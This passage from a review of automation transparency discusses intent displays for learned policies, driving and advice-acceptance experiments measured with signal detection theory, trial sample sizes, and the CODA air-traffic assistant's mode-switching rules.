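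In Endsley's account, people have to perceive a situation before they can understand it, and understand it before they can project what will happen next. The levels of the SAT model do not build on one another in this way. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected result. That would suit much of adaptive automation, where operators often have no time to read the system's reasons.

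Selkowitz and colleagues tested the robot's display on people who also had to watch a simulated environment for threats. Each participant used four versions, one with level 1 alone and the others cumulatively adding reasons, projections and uncertainty. Participants predicted the robot's future state better with projections than with either simpler version. They also understood its reasons better than when the display gave reasons without projections, perhaps because seeing the expected result of a choice makes its purpose clearer. The gains were modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in understanding. Showing uncertainty brought no further benefit, and none of the additions increased reported workload.

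Participants also trusted the robot most when they saw its projections. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it, since Chen and colleagues expect a transparent display to lower trust in an unreliable system.

### Displaying the intent of a learned policy

The SAT model assumes the system has a goal and a plan to show. A learned policy, the part of a system that turns the current situation into an action, may store neither. For example, a policy trained by reinforcement learning may just convert sensor readings into a steering angle, in which case any statement of its goal is someone's interpretation.

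Some learned systems calculate a path that a separate controller then follows, and the display can draw that path. If the policy produces steering commands directly, developers can train an extra output to predict where the vehicle will go, but the steering does not depend on this output. The display then shows a forecast, which may be wrong in the unusual situations where the driver needs it.

Another approach is to run a copy of the policy ahead of time in a simulator. From the current situation, the policy chooses an action, the simulator calculates the result, and the cycle repeats. This produces a likely path even though the policy never planned one. Running the simulation many times, with other vehicles behaving slightly differently each time, gives a spread of paths that the display can show as a widening band.

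However, errors in the simulator accumulate. If each step has a 98% chance of matching reality closely enough, and the errors are independent, a run of 20 steps has only a 67% chance of matching throughout. The simulation also starts from what the system has detected. If the system has missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian will be missing from every simulated future, and all the paths will look safe.

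When the policy chooses among a few actions, a display can show the most likely one. Suppose an aircraft's policy gives "hold altitude" a score of 55%, "descend" 40% and "climb" 5%. If the system selects actions at random in these proportions, it will descend in 40% of such cases. If it always takes the action with the highest score, it will hold altitude until the situation changes. The operator can't tell from the scores which method the system uses, or how likely it is that holding altitude is safe. Developers should check such percentages against records before displaying them as forecasts. When the display gave an action an 80% chance, the system should have taken it about 80% of the time.

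Even an accurate percentage may not help much. Chen and colleagues reviewed studies of how people read uncertainty and found the results far from consistent, but they suggest that ranges and graphics are generally easier to use than numerical probabilities.

The designer also has to choose the preview time, which is how many seconds ahead the display shows the planned path. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a three-second path is 60 metres long. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres before braking and, slowing by 6 metres per second every second, needs another 33 to stop. The total is 63 metres, so when the displayed path first reaches an obstacle, the driver can no longer stop in time. A five-second path is 100 metres long and leaves nearly two seconds to notice the problem. A longer preview gives the driver more time, but the forecast becomes less reliable because other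 road users also have more time to do something unexpected.

The right preview also depends on the stage of the work. In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) recommend showing reasons and longer-term plans while people are planning or when uncertainty is high, and only brief cues during execution. They also suggest that people who know a task well need less explanation, because they can often infer the system's intent from its actions. They have not tested these design proposals in an experiment. An adaptive system would also need to preview changes in who is assigned which task.

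### When the system departs from the displayed plan

The crew whose aircraft flew past its descent point had a display of the plan, but the aircraft did not follow it. Other pilots in the same survey programmed a descent correctly but forgot to select a lower altitude on a separate panel. That panel overrode the programmed descent, so the aircraft stayed level.

A learned system can depart from its displayed plan because a safety limit blocks the planned action, because the display shows a forecast that has no influence on the controls, or because the system has made a sensible new plan and the display has not updated. If a remote vehicle loses its radio link, the operator may still see the old route while the vehicle follows a preset one. For this case, Chen and colleagues report Kilgore and Voshell's suggestion that the display mark where contact was lost, where the vehicle had been heading,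 and where it will go under its current instructions.

Where possible, developers should display the plan that the controller actually follows, after any safety limits have been applied. They can also have a separate program compare the plan with the measured result. In the case of the missed descent, such a program could have warned the crew within seconds that the aircraft was not descending as planned, without having to identify the cause. This check is particularly useful for a learned policy because it works even if nobody can explain the policy's choice.

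A small departure from the displayed path may be harmless, so the program needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight, gusts of wind set off warnings, and if it is too loose, warnings come late. A more basic limit of the check is that a car can follow its displayed path exactly and still hit a pedestrian it has not detected.

### A driving study of silent failures

In a silent failure, the automation misses a hazard and gives no warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether displays could help drivers notice such failures in a partly automated car. They recruited 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who owned or were familiar with such cars, and assigned 12 to each of four conditions. One group had no added display, another saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and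 the last saw both. Half the drivers drove by day and half by night.

In a motion simulator, each driver faced six silent failures, meaning that no alarm sounded. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as roadworks, and three involved hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Depending on the group, the display left out the box around the hazard, drew a path into the hazard, or did both.

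| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness, detection boxes against no display | 0.61 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.04) |
| Situation awareness, boxes alone against boxes with path | 0.45 points higher (0.04 to 0.87) |
| Trust, planned path against no display | 15.5 points higher (2.4 to 28.7) |
| Trust, boxes with path against no display | 20.8 points higher (8.0 to 33.5) |
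| Successful takeover, all displays | No significant overall effect |

Drivers' ratings of their own awareness ranged from 2.3 to 7, and their trust scores ranged from 0 to 91. Overall, drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events. Showing the planned path raised trust even though the car failed in the same six places for everyone, so the extra trust wasn't based on better performance. Someone who tested the display only by asking drivers whether they trusted the car would have concluded that showing the path was a success.

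It is less clear whether the displays prevented collisions. Drivers with higher awareness were more likely to take over in time, and in a further statistical model all three displays appeared to help indirectly by raising awareness. However, the direct comparison did not confirm that showing the planned path raised awareness. With so few drivers per group, the study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so it may have missed a real benefit. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path on the windscreen did improve takeovers in silent failures.

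Lighting had a much clearer effect. At night, the estimated odds of a successful takeover were about one fifteenth of those by day, and drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later. The authors describe a "night-time vigilance effect" with higher awareness in the dark, but their own results show slightly lower awareness at night. All the drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand. Someone whose car has worked perfectly for a year would probably be less alert.

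Other studies also found that adding intent information does not always help. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Bass and colleagues on automated air traffic control, in which people made better judgements when they were shown how uncertain the surroundings were, but adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. Stowers and colleagues found that people decided better but took longer to respond when a planning aid displayed more about its projections and uncertainty. In a convoy simulation in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), adding the age of the information to an agent's reasons made people more complacent.

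When the car in the driving study fails to detect a pedestrian, the only sign on the display is a missing detection box. The driver therefore still has to look at the road and compare it with the boxes, and has only a few seconds to do so. In a similar situation, some of Sarter and Woods's pilots took minutes to notice the missing symbols that indicated a lost signal.

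## Whether displayed reasons help operators catch wrong advice

A system that gives advice can also display its reasons, so that the operator can refuse advice that rests on a mistake. Researchers have tested this mainly with students, who chose between two plans while software, which was sometimes wrong, recommended one. In most of these experiments, the reasons helped people accept correct advice. The reasons were much less helpful for refusing wrong advice, which is a main purpose of having an operator.

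### Measuring how well people use advice

The hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice that people accept. The correct rejection rate, R, is the share of wrong advice that they refuse. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate, and someone who refuses everything has a perfect correct rejection rate. Signal detection theory combines the two into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (d-prime), and a measure of bias, c:

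d′ = z(H) + z(R)

c = ½ × [z(R) − z(H)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Textbooks usually write the formulas with the false alarm rate, 1 − R, which is the share of wrong advice that people accept. The equivalent formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(1 − R) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(1 − R)].

A higher d′ means operators are better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice. For example, an operator who accepts 90% of correct advice and refuses 70% of wrong advice has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.8, and a c of −0.38. Another operator who accepts 82% of correct advice and refuses 82% of wrong advice has almost the same d′ but a c of 0, meaning no bias.

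The sensitivity measure d′ combines how often people accept correct advice with how often they reject wrong advice, so it can rise when they accept more correct advice but catch no more errors. "Better sensitivity" in a study's abstract therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became better at catching wrong advice.

### Choosing a vehicle with imperfect advice

Much of the evidence comes from a computer task that a group at the University of Western Australia has used in several experiments. Participants choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. A vehicle scores higher for arriving sooner, being harder to detect and using less fuel, and the weights of these three qualities differ between missions. Symbols on a map mark conditions, such as rain, that change a vehicle's scores. Software called the Recommender calculates the scores and recommends one vehicle,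 and the participant either accepts it or picks the other.

Suppose a participant must choose between two vehicles, and the lower score is better. Vehicle 1 scores 30 and vehicle 2 scores 35, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds 10 to its score, so vehicle 2 is the right choice. If the Recommender misses the rain, it recommends vehicle 1, and a display of its reasons shows a bar of 30 for vehicle 1 with no rain symbol above it. The map still shows the rain, so the participant can find the mistake by comparing the map with the graph.

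In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave this task to 131 students. Each student completed 100 missions with a sparse display, which showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each quality, and 100 with a fuller display, which also showed its calculations. The advice was right 75% of the time, and students had up to 25 seconds per mission. About half the students also saw a label showing the Recommender's confidence.

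| Measure | Sparse, no label | Full, no label | Sparse, with label | Full, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .85 | .91 | .87 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .72 | .73 | .72 | .73 |
| d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| c | −.23 | −.40 | −.27 | −.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |

The fuller display improved d′, sped up correct decisions, lowered reported workload and increased trust in the Recommender. However, nearly all of the gain in d′ came from hits. In 100 missions without labels, the fuller display led people to accept four or five more pieces of correct advice but to refuse almost no more wrong advice. Judging by the spread of individual scores, the study was large enough to rule out an improvement in correct rejections of more than about six percentage points.

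This result is disappointing because whenever the advice was wrong, the graph contained the error that had caused it. Participants may have used the graph mainly to avoid arithmetic, since they could read the bars quickly but had to go back to the map to find a missing symbol.

Without advice, participants chose correctly in about 83% of their practice missions. With advice, they were right about 82% of the time using the sparse display and about 87% using the fuller one. The comparison is rough because they would probably have improved with practice even without advice, but it suggests that a mediocre adviser adds little unless people can see some of its reasoning.

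### Letting people ask for the reasons

Someone who asks for an explanation might read it more carefully than someone who gets it every time. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this idea, with 73 students in the first and 88 in the second. Both used the same task, with advice that was right 80% of the time. Participants got the sparse display on some missions and the fuller one on others, and on the rest they could choose.

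Participants chose the fuller display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although they didn't have to wait for it. In the second experiment, 21 people never asked for it and 12 asked every time. In the first experiment, people asked more often on missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often on missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Being able to choose didn't make them more accurate than having either display all the time, and in the first experiment it increased reported workload.

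When participants in the first experiment had no choice of display, the hit rate rose from .88 to .92 with the fuller display and c moved from −.30 to −.48, so people leaned further towards agreeing. Neither d′ nor the correct rejection rate changed reliably.

These averages can be used to estimate how many errors people caught. Rearranging the formula for c gives z(R) = z(H) + 2c. For the sparse display, z(R) is 1.18 − 0.60 = 0.58, which is a correct rejection rate of about .72. For the fuller display, it is 1.41 − 0.96 = 0.45, or a rate of about .67. The table applies these rates to 100 missions, with correct advice on 80 and wrong advice on 20.

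| Estimated outcome per 100 missions | Sparse display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 70.4 | 73.6 |
| Correct advice refused | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Wrong advice refused | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Right choices in total | 84.7 | 87.0 |

This is an approximation because it uses group means, and averaging each participant's c is not the same as calculating c from average rates. For the 2024 study, the same method gives correct rejection rates within three percentage points of those reported. The decimals are included only so that the columns add up.

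The fuller display thus led to about three more right choices on missions with correct advice and perhaps one more wrong choice on missions with wrong advice. That is a net gain if both mistakes are equally serious, as they were in this task, but in many workplaces they are not. For example, a pilot may lose a few minutes by rejecting a good route change but fly into a storm by accepting a bad one. On these estimates, the display would do more harm than good if accepting wrong advice were more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. The extra wrong choice may be due to chance, because the difference in correct rejections was not statistically significant.

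Leaning towards agreement can increase the number of right choices. When 80% of advice is right, both kinds of error are equally bad and d′ is 1.75, the bias that produces the most right choices is ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ 1.75, or −0.79. An operator with that bias would accept about 95% of correct advice and refuse only about 53% of wrong advice. The students' bias towards agreeing was weaker than this, so the fuller display moved them closer to the best possible score. But that score counts both kinds of error equally, so a plant that employs an operator to stop rare, dangerous errors should not aim for it.

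### Six experiments pooled

Tatasciore and colleagues were cautious about their own weak result and pooled it with their group's earlier work on the task, for a total of six experiments. On average, the fuller display raised the hit rate and d′, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload, and increased trust and perceived usability. But it also strengthened the bias towards agreeing and did not reliably improve correct rejections.

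The 2025 paper suggests that its first experiment found less because it switched between the two displays from mission to mission and let people study the map for six seconds before the advice appeared. The second experiment removed both features. Among people who had the displays in its last block, d′ was higher with the fuller display, so practice may matter as well.

The pooled analysis is good evidence that the fuller display helps students with this task, but six experiments from one group with nearly the same graph can't show that displayed reasons help in general. An earlier study by Bhaskara and colleagues, also on managing unmanned vehicles, found that greater transparency lowered both correct rejections and d′.

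People may examine displayed reasons more closely when they expect errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. According to the 2024 study's summary of the results, the fuller display helped them refuse wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. Developers are unlikely to deploy a very unreliable adviser, so operators are least likely to encounter the condition in which the display helped most.

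Higher stakes might also encourage checking. According to the 2025 paper, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found that people verified advice more and rejected more wrong advice when a mistake would cost them more. The 2025 experiment used the same kind of bonus and found no such effect.

### Reasons without a recommendation

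A recommendation may discourage people from examining the reasons behind it, since it already gives them an answer. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by showing the same calculations with and without a recommended vehicle. They divided 142 students into groups that saw no calculations, only the final scores, or the full working. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without. After each mission, students who had seen calculations also judged whether these were accurate.

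Participants judged the accuracy of the calculations correctly 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about one mission in 100. Recommendations had a larger effect on the choice of vehicle, raising accuracy from 85% to 89%, and participants also decided faster.

Showing calculations raised the accuracy of vehicle choices to 91% when a recommendation accompanied them, but did not improve it significantly when they appeared alone. Gegoff and colleagues had expected the opposite. However, their direct test of whether the benefit depended on a recommendation was not significant, so it is too early to conclude that reasons are useless without one. The experiment offers little support for removing recommendations in the hope of making people more critical.

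People sometimes decided faster when they saw more detail. Those who saw the full working took an average of 15.7 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 19.9 seconds for those who saw only the final scores. The symbols above the bars probably made it easier to see where a score came from.

### Confidence displays

The labels in the 2024 study by Tatasciore and colleagues read "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". Participants knew that these meant the advice was right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively, which was accurate. Overall, people who saw the labels did no better than people who did not.

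People did pay attention to the Recommender's confidence labels. When it was only somewhat confident, they took longer and refused 74% of the wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted less of the correct advice, 87% compared with 91%. The label changed how readily they agreed, but their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, measured by d′, was about the same in both cases.

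This is partly because advice that is right 60% of the time is still more likely to be correct than the alternative, so a low-confidence label gives operators no reason to reject it unless they find something wrong. The label can only help by prompting a check, and here the checks seem to have been no more effective than usual.

A study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter, which the same paper discusses, found that confidence displays reduced uncritical acceptance of advice about ice on the aircraft. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time, but low-confidence advice only 25%. Pilots could do well by refusing all low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so, although this meant also refusing it when it was right. Graded alarms have also helped people who had a second task to do. A label may be more valuable to someone who has no time to check anything else.

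The most worrying errors in learned components are those the system makes confidently, which can happen when the input is unlike anything in the training data. People in the vehicle experiment caught these errors least often.

### Avoiding a collision at sea

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied the same problem in ship navigation. Their participants were psychology students working online, not navigators. Each student steered a simulated ship away from another vessel with help from an aid called Caskade, and had eight seconds after the advice appeared to choose a turn. The students had learned that the rules of the road generally require a right turn to pass behind the other ship, but Caskade sometimes recommended turning left because that was safer.

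In the first experiment, 72 students read beforehand that Caskade took the rules into account along with safety and efficiency. They followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier study in which the aid did not take the rules into account. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time compared with 85%. Explaining an aid beforehand is attractive because it takes no time during the work. However, this comparison does not isolate the explanation's effect, because the aid itself had also changed and the results come from separate studies.

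The students were also poor at telling when Caskade was wrong. They followed 72% of its correct advice to turn and 68% of its wrong advice. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1, compared with about 2 in the vehicle task. Each student received only four wrong recommendations.

The second experiment, with 56 students, added a confidence percentage to the advice for half of them. The percentage had no significant effect on compliance, safety or trust. Students who saw it followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others. The standard errors imply a 95% interval for this difference from about 7 points lower to 26 points higher, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the percentage made students considerably more likely to follow wrong advice.

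The percentages were not very informative either. On easy problems, Caskade was always right but displayed 75–80% confidence. On hard ones, it was right about 59% of the time and displayed 65–69%. A student who took these numbers literally would have seen little difference in reliability between the two. A better-calibrated display might have worked better.

A 2024 study by van de Merwe and others used actual navigators as participants. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft count it among the studies of experts that have generally favoured transparency, but they also cite it as a reason for caution when navigators have little time to decide.

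### Why the reviews disagree

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), one of the earliest reviews, covered five studies. Information about a system's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies adding further information made it worse. A 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft found promising evidence but no consistent gain from each additional layer of information.

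van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched more widely and found 17 experiments. They report an overall trend in favour of transparency, especially when people respond to proposals. In one experiment, participants became better both at accepting correct proposals and at refusing wrong ones, so the pattern in the vehicle task is not universal. Several of the studies published too few statistics for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

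Two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about the average effect of transparency. Pharmer and colleagues report that Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found that transparency improved accuracy and speed and increased reliance on the automation. However, Pharmer and colleagues call the effect on accuracy large in one place and small to medium in another. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

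These results are less contradictory than they look. If the true benefit varied from one display to another, with an average of 0.3 standard deviations and a spread of 0.5, and each study measured its own effect with a standard error of 0.3, about seven studies in ten would find a benefit. A reviewer who counted them would see a positive trend. Yet a meta-analysis of ten such studies would have a 95% interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.66, which includes zero, so it would leave open whether there was a benefit on average.

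The reviews also average results from studies that define transparency and performance differently. "Transparency" may mean a graph of calculations, a confidence percentage, instructions before the task or a message from a robot, and "performance" may mean accuracy, speed or the number of targets found. Greater reliance improves average accuracy when the system is usually right, so a meta-analysis can find a real benefit even if operators catch no more errors. For a safety decision, a separate average of how often operators reject wrong advice would be far more useful, but few studies report the data needed to calculate it.

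### From students to professionals

Of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, 12 used participants who were not experts in the task and only four used people with relevant experience. Two of those four studied car drivers, and the other two studied airline pilots and licensed nuclear operators.

The nuclear study, Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), consisted of three experiments in a full-scale simulator. In two, the displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing, and crews responded faster, detected more deviations and reported lower workload. In the third, a single automated agent started up the whole plant, and separate screens showed its activities. Crews with these screens detected fewer deviations and checked less information than crews without them. Watching the agent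 may have taken attention away from the plant, much as visible coefficients took people's attention away from unusual apartments.

The pilots in the review evaluated plans for diverting aircraft to other airports. When they saw more of the planner's reasoning, they verified its plans less. That saves time if the plans are good, but it also means professionals can rely on an explanation instead of checking.

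The size of the effects in the student experiments probably doesn't carry over to professional work. Experts have information about the process that the software lacks, so they can reject advice for reasons that aren't displayed. But the students had better conditions for catching errors than most operators do. They knew the advice was imperfect, saw it fail every few minutes and learned after every mission whether it had been right.

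It seems likely that in other settings, too, an explanation can increase agreement without making people better at spotting errors. The pilots checked less, and in the radiology trial described earlier, explanations designed for doctors did not reduce their reliance on wrong advice.

### What an adequate trial needs

A trial that is meant to show whether a display helps operators catch wrong advice has to contain enough wrong advice. Suppose operators refuse 60% of it with the old display and developers hope for 80% with the new one. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of cases needed with each display is:

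(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.60)² ≈ 78

The trial needs about 80 independent cases for each display. One operator's judgements are not independent, because some people are more sceptical than others. If each operator judges eight wrong recommendations and these judgements have a correlation of 0.2, the trial needs 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 times as many cases. This is about 190 cases, or 24 operators, for each display. The trial would need fewer operators if each one used both displays.

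Detecting smaller differences takes far more cases. The first 2025 vehicle experiment estimated correct rejection rates of 72% and 67%. A trial with separate groups would need about 1,300 independent cases per condition to distinguish those rates. The experiment had 73 people who each judged about ten wrong recommendations per display, or about 730 judgements per display. Each person used both displays, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but the experiment could still easily have missed a real loss of five percentage points.

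In real operation, advice might be wrong once in 1,000 decisions, so collecting 80 errors would take 80,000 decisions. Researchers therefore have to insert errors in a simulator. If they insert many, as in the vehicle task, operators stay unusually alert. A more realistic trial would give each operator a long run of good advice followed by a single error. This would also make every case independent, but it would require about 80 operators for each display. Few employers could spare that many licensed operators, so researchers may have to show each person several errors and allow for the extra vigilance.

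Trials should also include errors that are visible in the displayed reasons, like the missing rain symbol, and errors caused by something outside the model, such as a valve that a maintenance crew closed without updating the records. With the second kind, the reasons will look sound, and a display that makes them look more convincing could do harm. The vehicle experiments tested only visible errors. In some of their missions, the calculation contained a mistake but the recommendation was still correct, which stopped participants from refusing advice whenever they noticed a flaw. Other trials should include such cases.

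Participants should be people who do the job, and they should practise with the display until their results level off. The students in the 2025 experiments were still improving when they finished. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes testing remote operators of autonomous ships in high-fidelity simulators, with analyses registered in advance. Registration would help because researchers who have measured hits, correct rejections, d′, speed, workload and trust can usually find one that improved. Before a trial of a safety display starts, researchers should name the correct rejection rate as the main result. They should report the hit rate beside it so that an operator who rejects all advice doesn't count as a success.

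## How the operator sees who is doing which task

If a system only gives advice, the task stays with the operator. But when tasks can move between the operator and the system, an operator who loses track of who is doing what may repeat work the system has already done, or leave a task undone because they believe the system is doing it.

### What has to be visible when a task moves

Suppose a digital assistant is about to take over an air traffic controller's routine job of changing the four-digit code that identifies an aircraft on radar. The controller needs six pieces of information about the transfer. The table lists them for an assistant that waits for approval and for one that goes ahead unless the controller objects.

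| Information | Assistant waits for approval | Assistant goes ahead unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Current owner | Controller | Controller |
| Pending owner | Assistant | Assistant |
| Trigger | Heavy traffic forecast | Heavy traffic forecast |
| Time of change | On approval | In 15 seconds |
| Consequence of doing nothing | Controller keeps the task | Assistant takes the task |
| Way to refuse | Reject or ignore the proposal | Press "veto" before the countdown ends |

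Controllers are often in the middle of a radio call when a message appears, so they will often not respond. An assistant that needs approval to take a task will then leave it with the controller, while one that proceeds unless refused will take it. If one system can switch between these two arrangements, a controller who misses the switch may believe they still have a task that the system has just taken.

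The display also has to show the pending owner. If it showed only the current owner, a task due to transfer in five seconds would still appear to be the controller's, and the controller might start work on it. Showing what triggered the transfer helps the controller decide whether to refuse it. If the trigger was forecast traffic that the controller knows has been rerouted, the controller has a good reason to keep the task.

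### What CODA may take over

The developers of CODA, a prototype for controllers who handle aircraft between airports, have published its switching rules. Veyrié and colleagues let it take over only support tasks, such as code changes, standard arrival routes and reminders to pass on routine information. It may not take over a task that creates or changes an instruction for keeping aircraft apart. Any task it does take over must have limited consequences, and the controller must be able to see, interrupt and reverse it.

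The same action can be eligible for CODA's help in one situation and not in another. CODA may help with a speed change that smooths traffic flow, but the controller remains responsible for speed changes that separate two aircraft and for flights in a suspected conflict. But CODA cannot always identify the purpose of an action. If a controller deliberately delays an instruction to keep several landing sequences possible, CODA could mistake the delay for an overdue task that needs help.

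CODA has three modes:

- **Manual.** CODA monitors and informs, and the controller assigns every task.
- **Proactive-Light.** CODA proposes to take a task and waits for approval.
- **Proactive-Strong.** CODA starts the transfer itself and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto it.

Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes because more would be harder to track, and only two, manual and automated, would not allow for a proposal. In the final design, each flight appears as a card in the controller's column, in CODA's column, or between them if it is awaiting approval.

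### How CODA chooses a mode

CODA uses three indices: traffic, task load and the controller's mental state. Each has a current level and a predicted level, which can be low (1), medium (2) or high (3). CODA combines the two levels into a score:

score = w₁ × current level + w₂ × predicted level

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and a larger w₂ makes CODA react earlier to a forecast. CODA then takes the highest of the three scores and compares it with the thresholds for changing mode.

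Two safeguards prevent rapid switching between modes. The score needed to enter a mode is higher than the score at which CODA leaves it (hysteresis), and the score must stay past a threshold for a certain time (the dwell time) before the mode changes.

CODA may enter Proactive-Strong only if confidence in the mental state estimate is also above a set minimum, because these estimates come from sensors such as scalp electrodes and can be missing or unreliable.

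Veyrié and colleagues call the third index "Mental State/Readiness", but a high value means that the controller has less capacity in reserve and needs more support. Anyone who saw "readiness: high" on a screen would conclude the opposite. A label such as "support need" would avoid this misreading.

### An invented ten-minute episode

The paper gives no weights or thresholds, so the figures in this example are invented. The current level has a weight of 0.4 and the predicted level 0.6. CODA enters Light at a score of 2.0 and leaves it for Manual at 1.5. It enters Strong at 2.6 and leaves it for Light at 2.1. A rise has to last one minute to trigger a switch, and a fall two minutes. The minimum confidence is 0.7. The actual confidence is 0.8 until minute 5, when the scalp electrodes slip and it drops to 0.4. Each pair of numbers gives the current level and then the predicted one.

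| Minute | Traffic | Task load | Mental state | Highest score | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | Manual |
| 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 2.2 | Manual |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 2.6 | Light |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2.6 | Strong |
| 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 3.0 | Strong |
| 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | Unreliable | 3.0 | Light |
| 6 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | Unreliable | 2.4 | Light |
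| 7 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | Unreliable | 1.4 | Light |
| 8 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Unreliable | 1.0 | Light |
| 9 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Unreliable | 1.0 | Manual |

In minute 1 the sector is still quiet, but the forecast alone raises the traffic score to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. The score stays at that level for a minute, so in minute 2 CODA enters Light and proposes to take a code change. The card moves to the space between the columns and waits. In minute 3 CODA enters Strong, and the next card starts moving by itself, with a countdown and a short reason such as "predicted traffic and task load high".

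When the electrodes slip, CODA drops back to Light, and each new transfer needs approval again. This gives the controller extra work while traffic is at its peak. Dropping back is still the safer choice, but the controller has to see that a sensor fault caused it. Otherwise they might think CODA changed because traffic was easing.

If the estimate had been reliable, CODA would have stayed in Strong mode in minute 6. CODA uses hysteresis, so the score for leaving that mode is lower than the score for entering it, and 2.4 is between the two.

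Hysteresis can also fail unnoticed. With these weights, only nine scores are possible: 1.0, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0. If the developers set the threshold for entering Light at 2.0 and the one for leaving it at 1.9, no score would fall between them, and only the dwell times would prevent flicker.

### Where the published rules conflict

The table follows Veyrié and colleagues' statement that CODA can go no higher than Light without a reliable mental-state estimate. Their example episode also follows this rule. But in their list of transitions, CODA returns from Light to Manual if the estimate "becomes unavailable/low-confidence", however busy the sector is.

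Under that rule, the slipped electrodes would take CODA from Strong to Light and then straight to Manual. The rule for going from Manual to Light requires only a high score, so CODA would return to Light after a minute. It would stay there if the word "becomes" refers only to the moment the signal is lost. If "becomes" covers the whole time the signal is missing, CODA would fall back to Manual and repeat the cycle until traffic eased. The dwell time would slow the cycle but not stop it.

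Veyrié and colleagues also allow a stricter setting, in which CODA stays in Manual when the estimate is missing. That setting requires a condition on the move from Manual to Light, and the list has none. As written, the list fits neither setting. The simplest correction for the stricter setting is to add that condition. For the other setting, it is to delete the return to Manual when the estimate is missing.

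Taking the highest score creates another conflict. Suppose traffic and task load are both low on a night shift, but the sensors reliably show a tired controller, with a mental-state level of 3 now and 3 predicted. The highest score is 3.0, so CODA would move up to Strong within a few minutes. Elsewhere in the paper, a high mental-state value supports a move up only when traffic or task load also indicates demand. A drowsy controller with little to do may need more involvement, but CODA would take work away.

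Under the formula, traffic alone can also move CODA into Strong, even when the controller is alert and has few tasks. The confidence gate doesn't prevent this, because it only checks whether the mental-state estimate is reliable. Requiring at least two of the three scores to pass the threshold would fit the paper's description better.

Another advantage of a readable switching rule is that anyone can find these problems by reading a page of rules. A program could also check every case. Apart from timing, there are 4,374 cases, given 729 combinations of levels, three modes, and an estimate that is either usable or not. Developers should check the rules before any controller has to learn them.

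### A tree that compresses 729 states

There are 729 combinations because three indices each have a current and a predicted value, and each of these six values has three levels (3⁶). Nobody could learn the right response to each combination separately, so Veyrié and colleagues trained a decision tree to group them. The tree applies a series of tests, such as whether predicted traffic is high, and ends in one of three outcomes: increase automation, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

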